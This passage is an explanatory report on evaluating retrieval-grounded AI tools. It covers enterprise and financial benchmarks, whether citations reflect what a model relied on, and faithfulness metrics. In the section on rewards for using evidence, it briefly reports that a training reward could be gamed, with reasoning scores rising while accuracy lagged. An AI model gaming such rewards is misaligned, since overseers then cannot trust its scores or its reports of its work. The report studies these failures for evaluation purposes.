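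In July 2026 OpenEvidence launched EvidenceGrade, which scores the certainty of the literature that OpenEvidence cites (Pennic, 2026, *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI*). The score could warn a doctor that a claim rests on a small or preliminary study. It would not have exposed the ibuprofen error if the cited study was a good one of its kind, because the error was using that study to answer a question it did not cover.

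## What have tests of tools for company documents found?

Company files usually pile up in shared drives, inboxes and chat channels, without the editors whom legal publishers and medical societies employ to decide what belongs in a collection. In *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*, Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues (2026) simulated such files for an invented software company and tried to match the proportions found in real collections. Of about 500,000 documents, 275,000 came from the chat program Slack, 120,000 were emails, and only 5,000 came from the company's wiki, where staff write down procedures.

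An answer may depend on several of these sources. *WinSyn* (Sutradhar, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) describes a decision that first appears in an email, changes in a later discussion and ends up in a ticket or launch note. Each text may have been accurate when it was written. The files also contain near-copies, superseded drafts and project code names that mean nothing outside the company, and most employees can open only some of the files.

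### An exact quotation from the wrong version

Suppose the freight company cut its hotel allowance on 1 January 2026. Its 2024 travel policy reads "Employees may claim up to €140 per night for a hotel", and the 2026 policy has the same sentence with €110. The collection contains three copies of the old policy (on the shared drive, in an email attachment and in a folder for new staff) but only one of the new policy. In March 2026, a dispatcher asks, "How much can I spend on a hotel in Lyon?"

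The four passages are almost identical, so their search scores are too, and their order depends on trivial differences in the surrounding text. If the system passes on three passages and the old copies happen to rank highest, the model receives only the €140 figure and not the €110 one. It answers "up to €140 per night", quotes the 2024 sentence word for word and links to the right page of the 2024 policy. The dispatcher opens the link, finds the sentence, books three nights at €135 and loses €75. As with the replaced leave policy, comparing the answer with its source would not reveal the error.

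Sorting by date helps only if the system has the date each rule took effect. If someone copied the 2024 policy into the new-staff folder last week, the file may carry last week's date and rank as the newest. The old policy still applies to a stay in December 2025, so the company can't simply delete it. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses a test with four versions of each of 60 company rules. Some questions ask for the current value and others for the value on a past date. *VersionRAG* (2025) includes questions that give the date of the version they are about. These are easier than the dispatcher's question, which gave no date.

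*ContextNest* (2026), a proposal led by the software company PromptOwl for managing document versions, reports a similar error in an actual run. The researchers added outdated versions of six documents to a small invented collection, then asked 30 questions on which the old and new versions disagreed. One question was which error format the company's programming interfaces use. The search returned the archived standard but not the current one, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 confidently described the format that the company had dropped.

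That seems to have been the only outdated answer of the 30. With old versions in the index, the system passed 28 questions, and its other failure came from a search that missed the right document. With only current versions in the index, the same search method passed 27. The test shows that the error can happen, but it is far too small to show how often.

### Tables and scans

Outdated versions are also a problem with tables. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026) tests models on US Treasury Bulletins, whose tables have nested headings, changing units and many footnotes. Later issues often revise the published figures, so a model can copy a number exactly from one issue and still give an outdated figure.

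Older records may exist only as scans. *TreasuryQA Bench* (Tambi, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten AI agents on 70 questions about 1,435 scanned volumes of US Treasury records. Each question had one exact number as its answer. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5 running in Claude Code, succeeded in 64.8% of its attempts, while the worst, GPT-5.6 Terra in Codex, succeeded in 16.7%. About three quarters of the failed attempts ended in a wrong number, and the most common cause of failure was a misread digit (36%). Misread digits affected 7% of answers from clear scans and 56% of answers from very blurry ones.

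One question was about the combined balance of the states' unemployment accounts in June 1945. The correct answer is $6,679,298,407.45, but in 16 of 30 attempts a faint 8 was read as a 6, which made the answer $2,000 too low. The totals on the same page would have shown which digit was correct. If the text-recognition software supplied the 6, the model's answer matched the text it received but contradicted the document. Asking a second model is a weak safeguard, since for 62% of the wrong numbers, another agent gave the same number.

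Some of the documents contained errors. In seven tasks, the printed figure disagreed with the table's totals. The agents succeeded in 24% of attempts at these tasks, compared with 41% at the others. In 30 failed replies, the agent's check had pointed to the right figure, but the agent reported the printed one anyway. An instruction to answer only from the documents arguably encourages this.

These rates would probably be lower in an ordinary archive, because Tambi and colleagues chose their questions in a way that favoured faint figures. The researchers work for Veris AI, which built the simulated file store, and they released the test together with the company whose text-recognition service every agent used.

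### Right evidence supplied, or evidence to be found

In *Fin-RATE*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models both with the right passages supplied and with passages that a search had to find. The passages came from 2,472 filings that 43 companies had made to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The researchers wrote 2,500 questions for each of three tasks: explaining a detail in one section of a filing, comparing several companies, and following one company over several years. A comparison question needed 5.6 passages on average.

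The table shows the percentage of answers that three judge models, voting together, marked as fully correct. The search rows give the best result from five search methods, with five passages in the prompt.

| | One section | Several companies | Several years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts, evidence supplied | 92.4% | 82.7% | 85.9% |
| GPT-5, evidence supplied | 43.0% | 43.6% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, evidence from search | 26.2% | 10.8% | 18.8% |
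| Qwen3-235B, evidence supplied | 39.9% | 13.5% | 19.7% |
| Qwen3-235B, evidence from search | 23.8% | 3.6% | 5.6% |

The two conditions are not strictly comparable. The search tests used samples of 500 questions per task, and the samples for the two harder tasks included only questions that needed five or fewer passages. GPT-5 could also search the web when it was given the evidence. This may not have mattered much, since GPT-4.1 did slightly worse with web search than without it.

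Jiang and colleagues conclude that search is the main bottleneck. Search explains the drop between the two conditions, but even with all the evidence, GPT-5 did not answer 56% of the comparison questions fully correctly. About half of those answers contained factual errors, and nearly all the rest were incomplete. Even with perfect search, then, GPT-5 would have remained far behind the human experts. Newer models may have closed some of that gap.

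The researchers sorted errors into thirteen types, three of which concern the search. "Missing evidence" means that the search returned none of the needed passages, which happened on 75.4% of the comparison questions. "Sorting failure" means that the evidence ranked below third place. "Distractor evidence" means that the evidence ranked in the top three but made up no more than a fifth of the top five passages. This last label means little for questions that need only one passage, because that passage can't make up more than a fifth of the top five.

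The other ten types cover errors made after the search, including invented facts, statements that contradict the evidence, wrong calculations and confusion between companies or years. In one case, a model reported two revenue shares from the filings, 70% and 65%, but swapped their years. A reviewer who only checked that both numbers appeared in the filings would have missed the error.

No search method suited every task. Keyword search was better at finding the right year, while embeddings were better at finding passages about several companies. Merging the two result lists, a common remedy, did worse than either method alone on the single-section questions. The merged search put the needed passage in the top ten for 17.2% of these questions, compared with 41.2% for keywords and 27.4% for embeddings. The two methods returned almost entirely different passages, so merging them pushed good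 results down the list.

### Knowledge spread over messages and files

*Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data* (Choubey, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes HERB, a test built at the software company Salesforce that uses messier material than filings. It simulates a firm with 530 employees and 39,190 items, including chat messages, meeting transcripts, documents and code changes. One question asks who wrote and reviewed a product's requirements document. The document alone isn't enough to identify the reviewers, because their comments may be in a chat channel or a meeting transcript.

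The researchers tested the same models under four conditions. The scores are out of 100 and combine a judge model's ratings with a measure of how well lists of names and links match the correct lists. They are therefore not percentages of correct answers.

| What the model had to work with | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Search over the whole collection | 25.4 | 33.0 |
| Search over one product's files | 41.9 | 43.4 |
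| All of that product's files in the prompt | 76.6 | 38.8 |
| Only the evidence needed | 85.8 | 61.7 |

For Gemini, most of the loss came from searching. It scored 34.7 points higher when given a product's files in full than when it had to search them. GPT-4o did slightly worse with the full files, apparently because there was too much text for it to process well. The same collection can therefore cause mainly search errors with one model and many reading errors with another.

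Models drew wrong conclusions even when they were given only the right evidence. When members of a product's current team discussed documents from an earlier release, both Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 tended to assume that those people had worked on the earlier release. A reader who checked the source would find their names, but no statement that they had worked on that release.

Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-5.4, and reported search and answer results separately. With keyword search, the system found 68.4% of the needed documents and answered 68.8% of the questions correctly. With embedding search, it found 46.0% and answered 51.4% correctly. The share of correct answers can exceed the share of documents found because other documents sometimes repeat the same facts. Embedding search did worse even on questions written to share few words with their source, which should have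 suited it. Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues suggest that embedding models have seen little company jargon in training.

They also included 20 questions for which the documents contradicted each other, and the keyword system answered 18 correctly. But they left questions that ask for the latest document to future work, so the result does not show that the system would have found the €110 limit.

An answer can also leave things out. Sutradhar and colleagues generated four email archives, each covering a project of several months, and asked two GPT-5.4 agents 100 questions about them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agents averaged about 0.9 for faithfulness in each archive, but only 0.41 to 0.67 for completeness. GPT-5.4 also graded the answers, so the exact scores are somewhat uncertain. A manager who asked for a project's status could get a report that omitted a serious delay even though the emails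 supported every sentence, and checking the citations would not reveal the omission.

Better organization of the files can help. In *Follow the Entities*, Jeong, Jauhar and colleagues (2026) had software create a page for each person, project or product that appeared in several documents, with links to those documents. On questions from three benchmarks, including HERB and EnterpriseRAG-Bench, agents using GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 models scored 6.4 to 11.7 points higher on answer quality with these pages than the same kind of agent did when searching the plain files. Those models were newer than the ones in the original tests but still benefited from having less to search for.

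### Questions the files cannot answer

Many reasonable questions have no answer in a company's files, just as many legal questions had none in the articles behind Ask Practical Law AI. HERB includes 699 unanswerable questions, such as a request for links to demonstrations of competitors' products when nobody had shared any. The search agents recognized between 6% (o4-mini) and 64% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) of these as unanswerable. GPT-4o declined 88.7% when given no documents, but only 25.3% when given results from a combined keyword and embedding search. The higher rate was of little use, because without documents GPT-4o also gave almost no useful information on the answerable questions.

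In contrast, GPT-5.4 correctly handled all 20 unanswerable questions in EnterpriseRAG-Bench with each of three search methods. The newer model probably explains part of the difference, but the questions also differ, and there are only 20 of them. A system that failed on one such question in ten would still handle all 20 correctly about 12% of the time.

### Opinions reported as facts

The tests so far used systems that researchers had assembled. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, tested products that anyone could buy: ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM, Google's tool for answering from uploaded documents with citations. They collected 300 news articles, legal documents and academic papers on the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States. They then asked five questions, from a broad request for the main arguments to a detailed one about particular court cases,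 and supplied 10, 100 or all 300 documents. (ChatGPT accepted at most 100.)

One of the researchers checked the 40 answers sentence by sentence and found at least one unsupported statement in 12 of them. The rate was 40% for ChatGPT (4 of 10 answers), 40% for Gemini (6 of 15) and 13% for NotebookLM (2 of 15). The researchers attribute NotebookLM's lower rate to its use of citations. However, the products also differ in their models and how they handle documents, and with so few answers the gap could be due to chance. Half of the faulty answers from ChatGPT and Gemini were to the most detailed question, which both got wrong with every set of documents.

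Most errors were overconfident interpretations. Invented facts were uncommon, although several errors involved made-up quotations. The tools described a document as "written for a general audience" without evidence in the text. They also turned attributed opinions into general statements, such as by presenting a senator's view of TikTok's dangers, expressed at a hearing, as fact. In one of the more serious errors, ChatGPT presented a possible ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, a claim missing from the source it cited.

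When a tool misreads a source by dropping an attribution, most of the words stay the same, so a quick look at the source may seem to confirm the answer. For example, a sales manager's guess in a company chat that a customer will renew could become "the customer will renew". Hagar and colleagues advise journalists to check who made each claim as carefully as they check names and numbers.

### Permissions and products in use

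Access permissions can cause errors in two ways. A tool may use a file that the person asking has no right to read, which is a breach of confidentiality even if the answer is correct. It may also give a wrong answer because it enforces the permissions properly. If the freight company stored its 2026 travel policy in a folder closed to dispatchers, the tool could use only the 2024 copies to answer them and would give €140. A personnel manager checking a dispatcher's complaint might ask the same question, get €110, and conclude that nothing was wrong. No published test appears to measure how often either error happens.

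No independent published study appears to have measured how often an assistant installed at a company errs when it answers from that company's own files. Much of the research comes from firms with a stake in the technology. Salesforce built HERB, the search company Onyx led EnterpriseRAG-Bench, and Microsoft researchers wrote WinSyn. All three use invented documents because real ones are confidential. Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues acknowledge that chats written by a model lack the tangents and misunderstandings of real chats. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 852 tasks for *EnterpriseClawBench* from real workplace sessions with AI agents, but they could not release the data because it contained internal company material, so outsiders cannot check or repeat the test.

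## Does a citation show where the answer came from?

Most of the tests so far compared an answer with a reference answer or with the passages it cited. Neither comparison can show that the model relied on the cited passage, because an answer from memory can have the same wording and citation as one the model took from the passage.

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) names the two things a citation might show. A corroborative source supports a statement, while a contributive source helped cause the model to produce it. The paper uses the second term for documents in a model's training data. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) extends it to passages in the prompt, which is the relevant sense for a grounded tool.

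### How citations get attached

Many systems have the model write each citation along with the text. A model writes one token at a time, so it finishes a sentence before it writes the citation marker that follows. It predicts the marker from the passages, the question and that sentence, so it can cite whichever passage best matches the sentence, even if the sentence came from somewhere else.

Some systems add citations in a second pass. Command R+, a model that the company Cohere trained for grounded answering, first predicts which retrieved passages are relevant and which it should cite. It then writes the answer without citations and writes it again with them. (Westlaw's 2024 tool, which seemed to add its citations after writing the text, may have worked in a similar way.)

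A system can also add citations after writing an answer, by searching for passages that resemble the finished sentences. These passages played no part in producing the answer, and they can be a poor match for it. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) reports that the passage with the highest similarity score is not always the best evidence. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared citing during writing with citing after a draft. It found a trade-off between how many statements had citations and how many citations were correct. The quality of the search mattered most with both methods.

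### Planting words in another passage

If a citation records where a statement came from, adding a few irrelevant words to some other passage should not change the citation. Wallat and colleagues tested this in December 2024. They had Command R+ answer questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, using five Wikipedia passages for each. They then appended a short statement from the answer, typically two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin", to a different passage and ran the question again.

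The result depended on which passage received the words. Command R+ cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when it was a random document, in 55% when the original answer had cited it for something else, and in 57% when the model had identified it as relevant but never cited it. The widely quoted figure that "up to 57%" of citations lack faithfulness comes from the last condition.

That figure is the share of reruns in which Command R+ cited the altered passage, in the condition where it did so most often. It does not measure how often the model's ordinary citations name the wrong source. It counts only reruns in which the old statement reappeared, which happened in 63–70% of cases across the conditions. If the model never cited the altered passage in the other reruns, the rate over all of them would be about 36–40%.

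Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test in September 2026 with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control. Their main version works as follows:

1. The model answers a question from five numbered passages and ends every sentence with one citation.
2. Software takes four consecutive words from a sentence, choosing the four with the most characters, and appends them to a retrieved passage that the answer did not cite.
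3. The model answers the question again. The software finds the sentence that best matches the original and checks whether it now cites the altered passage.
4. The software compares this with a run in which nobody planted the words.

The rate they report is the difference between the two runs:

rate = P(cited | planted) − P(cited | control)

In the Heath Ledger case, the planted words were "Heath Ledger plays the", which don't name the role. The prompt still contained the article stating that Ledger played the Joker.

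In this version of the test, the control rate is always zero, because without the planted words the prompt is identical to the original and the model, running without randomness, gives its original answer. In another version, Khan and Bhuyan planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence, then counted any citation of that passage anywhere in the new answer. The raw rates were 79–90%, but the control rate was 100%, because they had selected only passages that the original answer cited, so planting the words made citations of these passages 10–21 points less common. When they counted only citations attached to the matching sentence, planting the words raised the rate by 11–20 points.

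The table gives the main version's results for the base model and for three search agents that other researchers had trained from it by rewarding correct answers.

| Question set | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
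| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Training for correct answers did not make the citations more reliable. The only difference from the base model that was unlikely to be chance was R-Search's higher rate on RAGTruth. The experiment could have missed improvements smaller than about seven points, but a large one would have shown up. The lack of improvement is unsurprising, since the rewards did not depend on which passage the agent cited. The agents were trained to run their own searches but had to answer from five fixed passages here, so they might cite differently in normal use.

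The test shows that surface wording affects which passage the model cites, so a citation is a poor record of where the answer came from. A change in citation does not prove that the answer came from memory, because the model may have read Ledger's role in the right article both times and chosen its citation by matching words. The test also does not measure how often answers come from memory. A model that ignored every planted fragment might still be answering from memory and citing suitable passages.

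Khan and Bhuyan also note that a model citing the altered passage could simply be following the instruction to answer from the passages, since that passage now contains the planted words. This is hard to believe for the Batman cartoon, but it may explain other cases. For 37% of the Natural Questions items, all five passages came from one document, so the altered passage was probably on the right subject. Nobody checked the flagged cases by hand. The planted words always came at the end of a passage, and all four models had seven billion parameters, so the rates may not carry over to the much larger models in commercial tools.

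Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, tested a larger and more recent model, GPT-5.4, and also found that presentation affects citations, though they did not measure reliance. They had the model search the web, then picked pairs of retrieved pages that supported the same fact. They rewrote one page of each pair both as continuous prose and as text with headings and lists, and had the model write the final answer again. The structured version received 0.5 more citations per answer on average, but the effect on whether GPT-5.4 cited the page at all was inconclusive. In one pair, both pages said that a passport must be valid for six months. GPT-5.4 never cited the rewritten page when it was prose and cited it three or four times when it was structured, while it cited the other page every time.

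When Selvam and Ghosh reran some of the prompts unchanged, 15% of the decisions about whether to cite the page were different. A planting test on a system with this much randomness needs repeated control runs, or researchers will mistake chance changes for effects of the planted words.

### Removing the cited passage

A more direct test is to remove the cited passage and see whether the answer changes. Cohen-Wang and colleagues remove random sets of sentences from the prompt, measure how likely the model still is to produce the original statement each time, and estimate each sentence's influence from the results. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 runs were enough to identify the two that mattered most.

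Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, combine removal with the reverse test, which keeps only the cited text. Let r be the statement, C everything supplied and E the cited sentences. The first score is how far the statement's log-probability falls without E, and the second is how well it holds up with E alone:

drop = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)

hold = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)

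Suppose a model gives "six weeks" a probability of 0.9 with all four passages on parental and sick leave in the prompt, 0.3 without section 4.2, and 0.8 with section 4.2 alone. With natural logarithms, the drop is 1.10 and the hold is −0.12. Their sum, 0.98, indicates that section 4.2 mattered and was nearly enough on its own.

Removing the cited passage gives a misleading result when the collection contains duplicates. If the prompt has two copies of section 4.2, removing the cited one hardly changes the answer's probability, although the model may have used it. A small drop can also mean that the model can produce the answer from its training alone, but it may still have used the passage when it was in the prompt.

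Chuang and colleagues used the combined score to choose among possible citations and to train a model. The model's average citation score on a benchmark rose from 73.8 to 79.1, but GPT-4o graded those citations for support, so the gain doesn't show that the answers relied more on the cited text. Their results suggest that tracing influence can help users find support. Llama-3.1-8B scored 19.7 when prompted to write its own citations and 68.9 with citations chosen by the removal method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues. Part of that gap may be due to a small model's difficulty following a citation format, and the removal method needed 256 extra runs to reach its score.

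### Changing what the passage says

An alteration test leaves the passage in place but changes a fact in it. Someone could change "6 weeks" to "5 weeks" in section 4.2 of a test copy of the leave policy and ask the question again. A model that reads the passage should answer five. If it still answers six, the number came from somewhere else.

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested six small open-weight models on questions with Wikipedia passages. They replaced a value, such as a date, everywhere it appeared in the passages. They counted an answer with the new value as coming from the passages and an answer with the old value as coming from the model's memory. Depending on the model, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the usable answers kept the old value. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the rate rose from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest, with 14 billion parameters.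 The smaller Llama-3.1-8B had the highest rate of all six, so size isn't the only factor.

Answers from memory had citations about as often as other answers. In the four models with at least three billion parameters, 89–100% of the answers from memory cited a passage that had been changed to give a different value. A reader who opened the passage would have seen the conflict. In ordinary use, when the model's memory and the passage agree, opening the passage would not reveal that the answer came from memory.

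The details of the edit make a large difference. When Abbas and colleagues changed the text of the passages but forgot the titles, the measured rates roughly doubled. The size of the change also matters:

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B, old value kept | Qwen2.5-14B, old value kept |
|---|---|---|
| 2–5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18–40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120–200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

Models seem to reject a date more often the less plausible it is, so some of the answers counted as coming from memory may come from models that would have used the passage if its date had looked reasonable. The test may also undercount answers from memory, because a surprising date may draw the model's attention to a passage it would otherwise have ignored. These rates measure what a model does when its memory and the documents conflict, which is only a rough guide to what it does when they agree.

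In about a quarter of its cases, Qwen2.5-14B reported both the altered value and the value it had learned, and objected that the source looked wrong. This is more useful than giving either value alone. The main analysis counts these 140 answers as coming from the passages. Without them, the model's rate of answering from memory rises from 13.3% to 20%. The smaller Qwen models almost never objected.

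Altering documents and rerunning every question is slow, so Abbas and colleagues looked for a faster way to detect answers from memory. They scored ten methods on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing one passage at a time scored only 0.54–0.67. Comparing the probability of the disputed value with and without the passages did best, averaging 0.79, but they say this detects whether the model had memorized the value, not whether it answered from memory. It was also too inaccurate to act on when so few answers came from memory.

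Standard software for checking whether a citation supports an answer did no better than chance at this task. Abbas and colleagues explain that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That explains ordinary use well, but it can't explain this result, because no passage contained the old value after the edit. The software must have overlooked the changed value.

### What happens inside the model

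Researchers can also examine a model's internal computations for signs that it relied on a source. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied what determines whether Llama-3.1-8B adds a citation. They gave it questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" with either a document that contained the answer or a similar sentence about something else. They then copied internal values from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching, and measured whether the model became more or less likely to start a citation.

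Whether the model cited the document depended largely on whether the same name appeared in the document and the question. The question was identical in both runs, but copying the model's internal values at the word "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other was enough to restore or remove the citation. The values at the point where the model produced the answer mattered less than van Dort and Heuss had expected. A 20% amplification of the components involved in citing restored over 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on the answers' accuracy. This suggests that answering and citing are at least partly separate processes.

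One small model is not enough evidence for that conclusion. Van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produces its answers, so they could not compare the two processes directly. Their experiment also made name matching a good strategy, because the irrelevant documents were about other subjects. A harder test would use a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital.

Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026), in *FACTUM*, looked for internal differences between supported and unsupported citations in longer reports by two Llama models. The parts of the network that researchers associate with stored knowledge were more active for supported citations, although one might expect heavy use of memory to go with unsupported ones. Dassen and colleagues suggest that the model may be using stored knowledge to confirm what is in the passage. If so, memory and the passage can both contribute to the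 same sentence, so asking which one an answer came from may be the wrong question.

### Rewards for using the evidence

Some researchers have begun training models to use the evidence they retrieve. In *Beyond Correctness*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025) added a reward for reasoning that follows from the documents an agent has just retrieved. Across seven question sets, the share of reasoning steps that met this standard rose from 60.8% to 69.7%, and the share of correct answers rose from 43.1% to 44.7%.

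The first gain may be partly an artefact, because the same model graded the reasoning steps during training and the final results. The reward could also be gamed. When Xu and colleagues applied it from the start of training, the reasoning score rose to 76.6% but accuracy was only 43.3%, so they introduced it gradually. They did not test citations, and written reasoning that follows from a document does not prove that the document produced the answer.

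Other training methods reward the citations themselves. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) describes a reward for search agents that depends partly on whether the agent supports each step with a correct citation. *STAMP* (2026) checks which cited documents support the required evidence, then rewards the search step that first found them. This treats citations as a record of how the agent worked, so if the agent used one document but cited another that it found later, the reward would go to the wrong search.

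Khan and Bhuyan propose using their planting test as a penalty during training, so that a model loses reward whenever its citation follows the planted words. They have not tried this. A model could learn to ignore stray fragments at the end of a passage without becoming more likely to cite the passage it used.

### Does reliance matter to the user?

There is a good argument that users who have checked that a cited passage applies and supports the answer can ignore whether the model relied on it, because knowing that would tell them little more. A lawyer often remembers a rule first and looks for a case afterwards, and the judge cares only whether the case supports the rule. Likewise, if section 4.2 is in force and gives new staff six weeks, the employee can take six weeks however the model arrived at the number.

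Wallat and colleagues argue that in law and medicine it isn't enough for a cited passage to support the answer, because the documents are hard to interpret and a simple check may miss a mistake. But a model can rely on a passage and still misread it. Westlaw's tool may well have relied on the *Robers* opinion when it reversed the holding. When a text is difficult, having a competent reader check the passage is more useful than proving that the model used it.

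Whether an answer came from the cited document matters more when the document changes. Suppose a hospital's tool has been giving the right dose from what its model learned in training, while citing the hospital's guideline. Checks would show that the guideline supports those answers, but not that the tool would follow a change to it. If the hospital then lowers the dose, the tool may keep giving the old one with a link to the new guideline. Doctors would notice the error if they opened the link, but they may have stopped checking after months of correct answers.

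The risk that a model answers from its training rather than the document it cites is probably greater for published law and medicine than for private files. A model may have learned a well-known guideline or court decision in training, but not a freight company's leave policy. It could still have learned how much leave such policies usually grant, and give that figure when the company's rule is unusual.

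Reliance also matters to anyone who treats a citation as evidence of how the system works. If the travel tool gives the old hotel allowance and cites one of three copies of the 2024 policy, an administrator may remove that copy and find that the answer doesn't change. When a model misreads a passage, a search for sources that support its false statement may find nothing. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that tracing influence can still find the misread passage. Worledge and colleagues argue that legal drafting needs both kinds of source, one to show that a document follows the law and the other to show where its concepts came from.

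An organization that controls its own collection can test for this without access to the model's internals. Before the hospital changes its guideline, its staff could change the dose slightly in a test copy of the collection, everywhere it appears, and ask the tool the usual questions several times. If the answers still give the old dose, the hospital has found the problem before any doctor relies on the new guideline. Customers of a legal publisher can't edit its database, so they would have to wait for a real change in the law or ask the publisher to run the test.

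## How should faithfulness to sources be measured?

Most evaluations check only whether the passages support the answer, not whether the system relied on them. Evaluators usually split the answer into single claims, pair each claim with passages that might support it, judge whether they do, and add up the results. They now mostly use another language model for the judging, and often for the splitting too.

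### Scoring one answer

Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, asked four chat assistants about 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, then compared the answers with the web pages they cited. Their software splits each answer into short units, keeps only those that state something factual, and rewrites each one to make sense on its own, for instance by replacing pronouns with names. It then cuts the cited pages into 500-character chunks and gives the five most similar to each unit to a judge model, which labels the unit as supported, contradicted or unverifiable.

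Any of these steps can go wrong. If an answer reports that a false rumour is circulating online, a careless split into units keeps the rumour but drops its attribution, and the judge marks an accurate answer as wrong. Vykopal and colleagues labelled such units separately and left them out of the score, but then nobody checks whether the answer attributed the rumour to the right people.

The evaluation's own search can also miss evidence. On health topics, the judge found support for 77.3% of Qwen Chat's units when it could use every cited source, and for 80.8% when it could use only credible ones. Adding sources should not reduce support. The wider search may have filled some of its five places with less useful chunks, or the two figures may cover different sets of answers.

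The freight company's leave policy can serve as a worked example. The prompt again contains sections 4.1 and 4.2 of the 2026 policy, the replaced 2023 policy and the sick-leave rule. The tool's answer makes four claims:

| Claim | Citations | Do the passages in the prompt support it? | Do its citations support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new employee can take six weeks at full pay | section 4.2 | yes | yes |
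| A new employee can take ten further weeks unpaid | section 4.2 and the sick-leave rule | yes | yes, but only section 4.2 helps |
| After twelve months' service, paid leave rises to 16 weeks | none | yes (section 4.1) | no |
| Employees must give eight weeks' notice | none | no | no |

Three common measures give different scores for this answer:

share of supported claims = claims that the supplied passages support / all claims = 3/4 = 75%

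citation recall = claims that their own citations fully support / all claims = 2/4 = 50%

citation precision = citations that support at least part of their claim / all citations = 2/3 = 67%

The share of supported claims measures faithfulness. Citation recall measures how much of the answer a reader can confirm by opening the links, and citation precision measures how many of the links support the claims they are attached to. If the tool attached all four passages to every claim, its recall could rise to 75%, but its precision would fall to 19% because only 3 of its 16 citations would support their claims.

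### From attribution to leaderboards

These measures build on the "according to" test of Rashkin and colleagues. In 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang had crowdworkers judge the citations of commercial search engines. ALCE, a benchmark from the same year, used a natural language inference model, a classifier trained to decide whether one text follows from another. RAGAS, a widely used evaluation tool, prompted a general language model to make the same judgment. Checking an answer fact by fact goes back to FActScore, also from 2023, which compared each fact with Wikipedia.

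FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google, applies a stricter standard. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, collected 1,719 requests, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens. Judge models grade each response as a whole and fail it if it contains even one unsupported claim or does not address the request. Google DeepMind (2025) keeps some of the requests private, which makes it harder for developers to tune a model to the test.

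The best score fell from 83.6% in the first version, in January 2025, to 74.2% in the second, in December 2025. An experimental Gemini 2.0 Flash got the first score, and the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro got the second. Cheng and colleagues kept the same prompts for the second version but replaced the judges and changed their instructions, so the lower score doesn't show that models had become less faithful.

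The other main benchmark comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with 105 requests, each a few sentences long, on topics such as the effects of sport on society. Systems had to answer from a large collection of web pages in at most 400 words, with citations for each sentence. The organizers scored retrieval, completeness and support separately, so poor citations were visible even when a system retrieved well.

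TREC scores each sentence as a whole, giving it 1 point if the cited passage fully supports it, 0.5 if the passage partly supports it, and 0 if the passage doesn't support it. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a three-sentence answer in which one sentence is partly supported by its citation, one is fully supported, and one has no citation. Precision is the total score divided by the number of citations, (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75, and recall is the total score divided by the number of sentences, (0.5 + 1)/3 = 0.5.

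To save money, TREC's assessors read only the first passage cited for each sentence, although systems in 2024 could cite up to 20. Under this rule, the sick-leave citation in the leave answer would go unread, and precision would be 100% instead of 67%. Precision is meant to penalize needless citations, but a system can add them after the first without lowering its precision.

### Claims or whole answers?

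The same answers can look reliable or unreliable depending on whether support is measured per claim or per response, and a vendor could advertise either figure. If a response makes ten claims and each independently has a 95% chance of being supported, the chance that all ten are supported is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 69.0% on FACTS Grounding would correspond to support for about 96% of claims if each response contained ten claims and errors were independent.

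Real errors are not independent, so the same share of supported claims can go with very different shares of fully supported answers. Suppose 100 answers make ten claims each, and 950 of the 1,000 claims, or 95%, are supported. If the 50 unsupported claims are concentrated in five answers, 95% of the answers are fully supported, but if each is in a different answer, only 50% are.

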